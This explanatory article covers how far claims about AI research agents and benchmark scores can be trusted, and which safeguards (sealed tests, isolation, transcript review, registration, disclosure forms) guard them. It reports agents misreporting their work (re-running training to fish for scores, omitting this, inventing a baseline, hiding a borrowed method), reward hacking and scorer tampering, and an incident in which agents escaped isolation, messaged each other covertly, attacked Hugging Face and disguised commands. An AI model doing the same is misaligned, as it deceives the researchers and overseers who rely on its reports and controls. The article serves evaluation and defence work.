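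On a generous reading, GPT-5.6 Sol's method achieved 35% of SDPO's gain over the baseline, but it also made training much slower. When Epoch AI compared the methods at similar running times and counted only the legitimate part, the figure fell to 15%, and even this seems to have come from techniques the model had already learned. In the full report, Owen (2026) puts Fable 5's share at 2%, which Owen and Bye count as no improvement.

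Both agents reported more than this. When they failed to make progress, they repeated nearly identical training runs until chance produced a better score. Their transcripts show them reasoning that this would falsely inflate the results, and Fable 5 described the repeats as "purely to fish for better checkpoints". Fable 5's write-up mentioned the repeats only in passing and only for some metrics, while Sol's omitted them. Both write-ups described the new mechanisms at length, although the mechanisms had little effect, and barely acknowledged the existing work the agents had drawn on. Few of the statements were false, and it was mainly the omissions that would have misled a reader. The researchers had to check every result themselves.

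Newer models, whose training data probably included the SDPO paper, did better but still fell short of SDPO. GPT-6 Astra got the highest score with a method based on a partial reconstruction of SDPO. Its account never mentioned SDPO, though it had searched the starting code for that name while working. This was plagiarism, at least in effect, because a reader who didn't know the earlier paper would have credited the agent with a discovery that really came from contamination. Epoch AI's test covers only one human method, so it can't show how well agents do research in general, but both of the original models made the same kind of overstatement in it.

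One of Fable 5's attempts at the CIFAR-10 speedrun produced almost no real speed-up but ended in a similar report. In its summary, the agent reported cutting the time from a baseline of about 12 seconds to 1.88 seconds, and it listed as its own achievements several techniques that were already in the program it had been given. The actual starting time was about 2.17 seconds, and the 12-second baseline appears nowhere else in the transcript.

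In *Can AI agents conduct open-ended AI research?*, Kirgis and colleagues (2026) ran what they call a shadow evaluation. They gave agents two research questions that human researchers had already worked on but not yet published, so the answers could not be in any training data. The agents did all the engineering. Those researchers then judged the resulting papers and rejected both, though two papers are too few to estimate a failure rate. Researchers who have spent months on a question are well placed to spot a hollow answer, but they may also prefer their own approach. According to *Evaluations and Measurement* (2026), the study came out of CRUX, an evaluation project at Princeton, and its authors recorded their predictions before the runs began.

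In *The More You Automate, the Less You See*, Luo, Kasirzadeh and Shah (2025) used controlled experiments to test for four flaws that a reader of the finished paper would probably miss: choosing a convenient benchmark, leaking data, misusing a metric, and selecting results after seeing them. Two open-source "AI scientist" systems, which automate the whole process from hypothesis to paper, showed several of these flaws to varying degrees. Reviewers who had the code and logs detected the flaws far better than reviewers who had only the paper. This fits Epoch AI's experience, in which the repeated runs were obvious in the transcripts but almost invisible in the write-ups.

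### Improvements that held up

Some agents' improvements have held up in independent checks. Fable 5's CIFAR-10 program was still 7.6% faster than the record after 200 timings, and the maintainer of the NanoGPT speedrun would have merged most of what Opus 4.8 and GPT-5.5 proposed. By April 2026, the speedrun's official history also credited four records to AI systems, each with a human partner. One of these systems, Station, found that the compiled program had been ignoring one of its settings for months, which no human contestant had noticed.

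METR sorted the NanoGPT records by how original their ideas were and rated the agents' four contributions as shallow or moderate. Shallow and moderate ideas, such as adopting a newly released software library, had produced most of the contest's total speed-up, and the agents' contributions looked much like recent human ones, so the rating is weaker evidence against the agents than it sounds. However, the official history contains only successes, and it doesn't show how many attempts failed, what they cost, or how much the human partners contributed.

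In March 2026 the AI researcher Andrej Karpathy let an agent tune the training code of a small language model for about two days. The agent tried some 700 changes and kept about 20, which together cut the time needed to match GPT-2, a 2019 model, by around 11%. When an agent keeps 20 changes out of 700, it may be selecting lucky results rather than real improvements. Karpathy's evidence against this is that the changes still worked when he combined them and applied them to a larger project, where a lucky random seed would not have helped.

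The successes are all improvements to an existing program with a numerical target, while Epoch AI and Kirgis and colleagues asked for new ideas or whole papers. Kinniment and colleagues found a similar division in METR's November 2026 results. Models usually matched or beat the skilled people METR had tested on coding and optimisation tasks. They were also improving on tasks that are hard to score, but METR has no timings to compare them with on those tasks.

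## Safeguards and what each leaves open

The speed-ups that AI agents found in the NanoGPT contest became credible only after METR's reruns and the maintainer's review. Such checks come at the end of a study and can't remove test answers from a model's training data or undo a lucky choice of metric, so a team also needs other safeguards before it starts.

### Who holds the answers

A sealed test, whose questions and answers stay private, protects premise 1 against the most direct kind of leak, but only if its holders keep it from everyone who trains models. The best-known dispute over this concerns FrontierMath, a set of unpublished, very hard mathematics problems that Epoch AI built with outside mathematicians. In December 2024, OpenAI announced that its model o3 had scored just over 25%, when other leading models scored below 2%. Fortune (2025) reported that OpenAI had paid for the benchmark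 and that the public learned this only on the day of the announcement. Epoch AI's associate director apologised after a contractor complained that contributing mathematicians had not known about the funding.

Epoch AI's *Clarifying the Creation and Use of the FrontierMath Benchmark* explained that OpenAI had commissioned 300 problems, owned them, and could see the problems and solutions. Epoch AI was still finalising a set of 50 problems whose solutions OpenAI would not receive. Epoch AI needed OpenAI's permission to name the company publicly, but it had been free to tell contributors that an AI company was funding the work. In the discussion of *FrontierMath was funded by OpenAI*, the post that opened the dispute, Epoch AI said it had a verbal agreement that OpenAI would not train on the problems.

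A promise not to train on a test still allows other uses of it. *Some lessons from the OpenAI FrontierMath debacle* argues that a company can make better systems faster if it can run a test whenever it likes, because it can keep whichever changes raise the score. Selecting changes this way would be adaptive overfitting, which threatens premise 2 even if no answer enters the training data.

Later scores give some evidence about whether OpenAI's access to FrontierMath problems inflated its results. According to Epoch AI's *GPT-5.4 set a new record on FrontierMath*, OpenAI had the solutions to 237 of the 290 private problems in the three lower tiers. GPT-5.4 Pro solved 52% of those 237 and 42% of the 53 held-out problems. The difference is not statistically significant, but with so few held-out problems its 95% interval runs from about −5 to 25 points, so substantial inflation is still possible.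 On Tier 4, the hardest, the model did worse on the problems OpenAI had, solving 25% of them and 55% of the others. GPT-5.2 Pro had earlier solved 18% and 50%, which Epoch AI's *New record on FrontierMath Tier 4* describes as "no evidence of over-fitting".

A model doesn't do better on problems because its developer hasn't seen them, so the held-out Tier 4 problems may be easier. If they are, the comparison could hide some inflation in scores on the problems the developer had seen. Epoch AI could check by measuring the gap between the two sets for models from companies that never had access to the problems.

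Sealing a test also keeps out people who might find its mistakes. Epoch AI's *Less than 70 percent of FrontierMath is within reach for today's models* reported known errors in 2% of the problems and assumed an error rate of 10% as a precaution. In May 2026, Epoch AI's *FrontierMath Tiers 1-4* announced that an AI-assisted review had flagged fatal errors in about a third of the problems. Epoch AI's *FrontierMath Tier 4 (v2)* records that the June update corrected 135 problems and removed 12, together 42% of the benchmark.

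Epoch AI now sets different access terms for a collection of unsolved problems. According to the collection's *FrontierMath* page, anyone can pay for access to the programs that check solutions, and no company can buy exclusive access. This makes comparisons between companies fairer, though small developers may not be able to afford the fee.

### Canaries, encryption and new questions

Someone has to store a sealed test and run every model on it. Public tests can use protections that take less work. A canary string, which auditors use to detect training on a file, also lets developers find and remove that file before training. Encryption keeps web crawlers from collecting readable questions. Angulo and colleagues also recommend publishing questions separately from their solutions and using a licence that forbids redistributing the test.

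Canary strings and encryption take almost no effort to add, but they depend on cooperation. Developers have to search their training data for the canary, and someone who pastes a question into a forum will probably leave it out. Encryption also fails against an agent that finds the key, as Claude Opus 4.6 did on BrowseComp.

Another safeguard is to keep replacing the questions, as LiveBench (White, Dooley and colleagues, 2025) does, so that models are less likely to have trained on the current ones. Al-Lawati, Lucas and colleagues (2026), in *LLM Benchmark Datasets Should Be Contamination-Resistant*, object that this takes a lot of work and makes progress hard to follow over time. If one model scores 60% on the spring edition and another scores 64% on the autumn edition, the autumn questions may be easier. Testers can rerun the older model on the new edition, but only while that model is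 still available. New questions also protect only against leaks in training, so an agent with web access during a test can still find an answer the same day somebody posts it.

If a benchmark's designers publish a program that generates questions, anyone can make a new set. But a model can still learn the template, so evaluators need to compare scores before and after changing names and numbers. Angulo and colleagues add that evaluators should choose those changes before scoring.

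A test can also consist of questions that nobody has answered. *FrontierMath Erdős*, by Adamczewski and Bloom, uses 68 selected conjectures posed by the mathematician Paul Erdős. All were open in August 2026, so there was no complete solution for a model to memorise. Because there was also no answer key, a model has to prove or disprove each conjecture in Lean, a language in which a computer checks every step. Of five models tested with a budget of $300 per problem, GPT-6 Astra solved 3% and the others solved none.

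Four models are tied at zero, so the test can't yet rank them. A correct argument also fails if the model can't write it in Lean. Each published solution leaves one fewer open problem to test with. Adamczewski and Bloom add that a famous problem may need only a small change to known methods, so even a valid proof may contain little that is new.

### A test that models can take but not study

Al-Lawati and colleagues propose publishing tests in a form that a model can answer but not learn from. When a language model reads a question, each of its layers computes two lists of numbers for every token, called a key and a value. The model uses them to look back at the question while it writes, and the software stores them in a cache. Instead of the question's text, the researchers would publish this cache and one more list of numbers for the last token. A model can continue from the cache to write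 an answer, but ordinary training requires the tokens themselves, which the cache doesn't contain. The answers would stay in plain text because they are of little use without the questions.

A cache fits only the model that produced it, so testers would have to translate it for every other model. Al-Lawati and colleagues cite experiments in which researchers joined parts of different networks with a simple mathematical map and lost little performance, but they have not built such a benchmark. Translation works better between models of similar design, so models that resemble the original could gain an unfair advantage, which would threaten premise 4.

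Storage is a smaller problem. Llama 2 7B's cache for 100,000 tokens takes up 50 gigabytes, but compression could reduce this to about 350 megabytes.

Secrecy is harder to guarantee. Al-Lawati and colleagues acknowledge that attackers have recovered text from caches, although this works less well on newer model designs. A simpler attack also seems possible, in which someone adds an instruction to repeat the question and lets the model continue. A model that can read a question well enough to answer it can probably write it out too.

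Even if the method worked, it would block only direct leaks, as a sealed test does. It also suits single questions better than agent benchmarks such as SWE-bench, where each action changes what the model reads next.

### Fixing the claim in advance

None of these test designs prevents a team from trying many analyses and reporting the best one. Advance registration addresses this threat to premise 2. Before the study, the researchers record the claim, the metric, the number of runs and the stopping rule, and deposit the dated plan where others can read it.

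The stopping rule matters because each extra test of the data is another chance to find a significant difference by luck. Suppose two models are equally good and a team compares them after each of five equal batches of tasks, stopping as soon as the difference is significant at the 5% level. The team will wrongly report a difference about 14% of the time.

Angulo and colleagues registered their audit of AI evaluation reports, and only one of their three predictions came true. They had expected system cards, the reports that developers publish with new models, to describe test conditions more fully than benchmark papers do, but they found the opposite. Because the prediction was on record, they could not claim to have expected that result. They also listed their departures from the plan, such as having only one of the two coders do the repeat coding that the plan required of both.

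A fixed list of tasks has a similar benefit. Adamczewski and Bloom cite the mathematician Terence Tao's complaint that people announce AI's successes in mathematics but not its failures, which makes the success rate impossible to know. They chose their 68 problems and the budget in advance and reported every result.

Registration somewhat limits researchers' freedom, although they can still report unplanned findings if they label them as such. Its main gap is that a team can experiment in private, find what works, and then register that result as a prediction.

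### Isolation, and graders out of reach

Once the study is running, the main concern is premise 5, that the system earns its score by doing the task. CAISI's *Practices for detecting and preventing evaluation cheating* gives the agency's current rules. Coding tests run fully offline. In cybersecurity tests, models may install software packages and visit approved sites, because a total ban would also block legitimate research, such as reading documentation. Evaluators also need to publish their rules, because restricting internet access can change scores a lot, as it did for Claude Opus 4.8. CAISI had to read other evaluators' posted transcripts to learn that they ran SWE-bench Verified offline, while CAISI did not.

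Isolation can also fail. Angulo and colleagues summarise an outside investigation of the July 2026 incident in which OpenAI's models escaped from a test environment. Supposedly isolated agents left messages for one another in a shared store of software packages, and a flaw in the same component let them reach the internet. About 1,200 agents exchanged more than 70,000 messages, and about 700 joined an attack on Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and datasets. OpenAI first said that the agents were looking for the test's solutions, but the investigators concluded that they were mainly looking for information on how the scorer worked. Blocking the network would not have stopped most of the agents from deriving the correct answers, which by OpenAI's account they had already done using a method that anyone could recover from the benchmark's published code.

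Protecting the grader is easier when a computer can verify the whole answer. Adamczewski and Bloom use two separate environments, neither with network access. The agent can change anything in the first, but only its proof file passes to the second. There, a program called Comparator checks that the file proves exactly the original statement, uses only Lean's standard axioms, and passes a fresh run of Lean's core checker. The researchers still have to trust the core checker, Comparator and the barrier that isolates them.

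Most software has no proof of correctness. CAISI recommends preventing agents from editing the files used in scoring and adding hidden tests that use different values from the visible ones. *EvilGenie* (2025) compared hidden tests with AI judges on programming problems. On clearly worded problems, no outright hack passed all the hidden tests, though some solutions based on rules of thumb did. *EvilGenie* therefore suggests running hidden tests first, to leave fewer cases for the judges.

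Telling the model not to cheat takes even less effort, but it is unreliable. *BAITBENCH* (2026) planted shortcuts in three machine-learning tasks and tested seven agents. Adding a rule to the prompt reduced the share of runs with reward hacking only from 60% to 54%. GPT-5.4's rate fell from 62% to 38%, while DeepSeek's rose from 51% to 59%, a change within the margin of error. Angulo and colleagues don't count such instructions as a safeguard because they work only if the system under test obeys them. Clear rules are still worth writing because they define what counts as cheating for every model and everyone who reviews its work.

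To protect premise 2 during the study, the team can do all its tuning on one set of tasks and open a second set only once, for the final measurement. Luck in picking the winner then doesn't inflate the final score. The measurement is less precise, however, because it uses fewer tasks. Splitting a 500-task test in half raises the standard error of a 60% score from 2.2 to 3.1 points. Algorithms such as the Ladder and Thresholdout permit some reuse of the second set. On a public test, outsiders can't verify that the team looked only once unless somebody else holds the final set and logs every request.

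### Reading the transcripts

After the runs, reviewers can look for hacks that got past these barriers. CAISI's *Using transcript review tools to find cheating at scale* (2025) describes a system in which three AI reviewers read each transcript, along with a list of known tricks, the score and the intended solution. Each reviewer points to suspicious messages and gives a confidence from 1 to 10, and a case counts as a detection if the average confidence is at least 5.

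CAISI started with AI reviewers that flagged too many cases, because people can discard false alarms but never see the cases the reviewers miss. The reviewers often flagged legitimate answers to hacking puzzles when they did not have the intended solutions.

False alarms can outnumber real hacks. Suppose 10 of 1,000 runs contain a hack, and a reviewer catches eight of them but wrongly flags 5% of the honest runs. Only eight of the roughly 58 flagged runs will contain a hack. Until somebody checks the flags, their number is a poor estimate of how often a model cheats.

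*Automated Transcript Analysis for Detecting Flaws in Agentic Benchmarks* (Mohl, Gardner-Challis and colleagues, 2026) introduces AI scanners for four problems: answers the agent can access, broken tools, tasks an agent can pass by guessing, and unclear answer formats. The scanners found confirmed problems in five widely used benchmarks, including some that people reading a random sample of transcripts would probably have missed. But they missed some cases, and their accuracy varied between benchmarks, problems and models. The people who judged the 742 test transcripts could see the scanners' output. If they overlooked a problem because a scanner hadn't flagged it, the measured miss rate would be too low.

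Reviewers also need to read enough transcripts. If a share r of them contain a problem, and a reviewer notices a share s of those, the chance of finding nothing in n transcripts is

(1 − r·s)ⁿ

If a problem occurs in 5% of transcripts, a person who notices 80% of cases has to read about 75 transcripts to bring the chance of finding none below 5%. A scanner that detects half of cases needs about 120. Mohl and colleagues give the same minimums. Rarer problems require far more transcripts. CAISI found grader gaming in 0.2% of its SWE-bench Verified runs, and by the same formula, the scanner would need about 3,000 transcripts for a problem at that rate.

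*Seven simple steps for log analysis in AI systems* (Dubois, Zorer and colleagues, 2026), a joint guide from the UK's AISI, CAISI, METR and others, recommends places to look first, such as successes that took suspiciously few steps, or models that solve hard tasks but fail easy ones. It also includes an example of a score that was too low. A model did unexpectedly badly on Cybench, and the transcripts showed that it had sometimes refused to continue because a step seemed too dangerous. A search for typical refusal phrases found only a few of these refusals.

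AI reviewers are still unreliable on longer research projects, and the best monitor on HackBench reached an F1 of only 65%. The transcript may also be false. The investigators of the July 2026 incident estimated that agents had deliberately disguised some commands in more than 7% of the transcripts. An evaluator therefore also needs network logs recorded outside the environment, where the agent can't alter them.

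### Controls, baselines and reruns

Even an accurate transcript can't establish premise 4, that the new method caused the gain. Researchers need comparisons for that, such as negative controls, which are runs that should show no effect if their explanation is right. Examples include training with random rewards and submitting empty patches to a coding benchmark, where any task that accepts one is broken. Each control requires extra runs and tests only the explanation it was designed for.

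Researchers should tune the baseline as much as the new method, in the same harness. If they pick the best of twenty versions of each method, the luck in the two scores cancels on average. But equal numbers of tries don't guarantee equally skilled tuning, because researchers usually know their own method best.

Repeating an experiment with different random seeds protects premise 2. Averaging ten independent runs reduces the effect of random variation between runs by about two-thirds, but it doesn't reduce the uncertainty from the choice of tasks.

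An independent team can catch mistakes that the original team repeats in every run if it has the code, the model and, ideally, the transcripts. After people discovered that models could read SWE-bench's project histories, outsiders used the leaderboard's published transcripts to assess how much this had affected the results. But a replication on the same leaked test will reproduce the inflated score, so a replication on new tasks is a much stronger check.

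### What gets reported

Readers can judge these safeguards only if the report describes them. Angulo and colleagues designed a disclosure form that accompanies each published score and has four fields:

- **Strata:** scores for subgroups of the test, such as rare and common diseases.
- **Elicitation budget:** the harness and its version, the limits on computing, the number of attempts, and how the evaluator chose among them.
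- **Contamination controls:** a status for each of the four training-time routes and for run-time contamination. The evaluator enters "controlled", "not controlled", "unknown" or "not applicable".
- **Regeneration:** whether others can generate a fresh version of the test.

"Unknown" is a valid entry because outsiders usually can't inspect a commercial model's training data. In one of the form's worked examples on run-time contamination, the evaluator turned off the network and reviewed the transcripts, but had no outside evidence that the isolation held. The form's rules require changing that entry from "controlled" to "unknown".

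Two outside coders applied the scheme to 41 documents to see how much evaluators already disclose. The audit kept 38 of them: 12 system cards, 19 benchmark papers and 7 third-party reports. Only 13% gave a full elicitation budget, although 92% mentioned some part of it. Two documents (5%) fully addressed direct contamination, and none addressed all five types. The coders looked only at the first capability score in each document, so better descriptions of later tests did not count. The sample is also small, and half of it came from seven organisations.

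The coders often disagreed. Angulo and colleagues measured their agreement with a weighted kappa, which corrects for chance:

κ = (observed agreement − expected agreement) / (1 − expected agreement)

Averaged over the eight questions, observed agreement was 0.759 and expected agreement 0.693, so κ was about 0.21. One coder who recoded some documents agreed with their own earlier answers at 0.84. κ is low partly because chance agreement is high when almost every answer is "absent", which lowers κ even if the coders rarely differ. That doesn't explain the results for strata and run-time contamination, where agreement was also poor on a measure that allows for rare answers. In more than half of the remaining disputes over run-time contamination, the coders disagreed about whether the question applied. The low rates of disclosure are therefore approximate, though full reports were clearly uncommon.

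Zhu and colleagues published the Agentic Benchmark Checklist in 2025 for benchmarks that test agents. As Mohl and colleagues describe it, 10 items concern whether only a system with the intended ability can do the task, 20 concern whether a pass means that the system did it, and 13 concern reporting. The checklist therefore mainly protects premises 3 and 5. Zhu and colleagues used it to find broken web links in the benchmark OSWorld and a file-system problem in SWE-Lancer that could have exposed answers.

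REFORMS (Kapoor et al., 2024) is a 32-item checklist for studies that use machine learning in other sciences. It covers a whole study, including its data, leakage, uncertainty and limits, so it is the most useful of the three for premises 1, 2 and 4 in an ordinary experiment. It is less suited to cases where an agent looks up answers during a test. A benchmark's designers can complete the Agentic Benchmark Checklist once, but they can't certify that no future agent will find the answers. Whoever runs the test has to report each time whether the agent found them, which is the main argument for attaching a form to the score.

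All three depend on honest answers. Angulo and colleagues acknowledge that their form makes a missing claim conspicuous but can't expose a false one.

### Secrecy and outside checking

The safeguards also conflict. Publishing tasks, solutions and transcripts helps outsiders find mistakes, but makes the answers available to models. FrontierMath's errors are a reason for more outside checking, although the broken public tasks in SWE-bench Pro are evidence that openness alone doesn't ensure quality.

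Keeping a test private is also difficult. Al-Lawati and colleagues point out that testing a commercial model through its developer's interface can expose the questions to that developer, while few companies will hand over their models' weights. A trusted third party could run the test on the model in a secure environment, but this limits how often people can test and raises the cost for small developers.

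As a compromise, CAISI suggests that evaluators publish transcripts for a representative part of the test and keep the rest sealed. It also suggests giving solutions to reviewers on request instead of posting them. This seems the best arrangement for most benchmarks, provided someone independent of the designers and funders can inspect the sealed part. Otherwise, errors there would stay hidden, and the published part can show only how common they are likely to be.

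### One claim from start to finish

Suppose a paper states, "Our method adds 4 points on a 500-item coding test." The new model resolved 320 tasks and the baseline 300, or 64% and 60%. The team had trained ten versions with its method and reported the best one. It had copied the baseline's score from an earlier paper. (All the results here are invented.)

A registered plan would have exposed the small number of tasks as a problem before any training. If the two models' results have a correlation of 0.5 across tasks, the difference between their scores has a standard error of 2.2 points, and a true gain of four points would be statistically significant only about 45% of the time. The team would need about 1,150 tasks to raise this to 80%. Alternatively, it can limit its claim to these 500 tasks, and then only the variation between runs matters.

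The team chooses the limited claim and starts again. Picking the best of ten versions would have added about 2.3 points even if the method were useless, so the team now uses separate tasks to choose among ten versions of the new model and ten of the baseline. It then trains each winner ten times with different seeds and tests them in the same offline harness. The new method averages 63.0% and the baseline 60.4%. If single runs have a standard deviation of 1.5 points, the 2.6-point gain has a standard error of 0.7, so chance is an unlikely explanation.

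Reviewers then read the transcripts and find that, in a typical run, the new model passed five tasks by editing a settings file that the scorer relied on. The baseline never did this. The team moves the file out of the model's reach and repeats the runs. The new model solves two of the five tasks legitimately, its average falls to 62.4%, and its gain over the baseline shrinks to 2.0 points.

Finally, an independent group tests both models on 500 bugs newer than their training data. The gain is 1.2 points with a standard error of 1.5, which is consistent with no gain or a gain of four points. The group can't tell whether remembered fixes contributed to the result on the original tasks.

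| Premise | Threat to the claim | Safeguard | Remaining gap |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | The models trained on the human fixes | New tasks | 500 are too few to detect a small gain, and later models may train on them |
| 2 | The team reported the best of ten versions | Registered plan, separate tasks for choosing, ten seeds | The team may have experimented before it registered the plan |
| 3 | The tests accept bad patches or reject good ones | Benchmark checklist, hidden tests, review by project maintainers | Other languages and kinds of software |
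| 4 | The baseline came from another harness and had less tuning | Equal tuning in one harness, negative controls | The team knows its own method better |
| 5 | The model looked up fixes | Offline harness | Isolation can fail, and a model may derive answers from the benchmark's code |
| 5 | The model changed how the scorer worked | Protected scorer, transcript review | Reviewers miss some hacks |
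| All | The paper leaves out what readers need to know | Disclosure form, published transcripts | Nobody verifies the entries on the form |

The team can now claim that the method adds about two points on these 500 tasks in this harness. To claim that it makes models better at repairing software, they would need to test it on a larger set of new tasks and have people judge whether the patches are fit to use.
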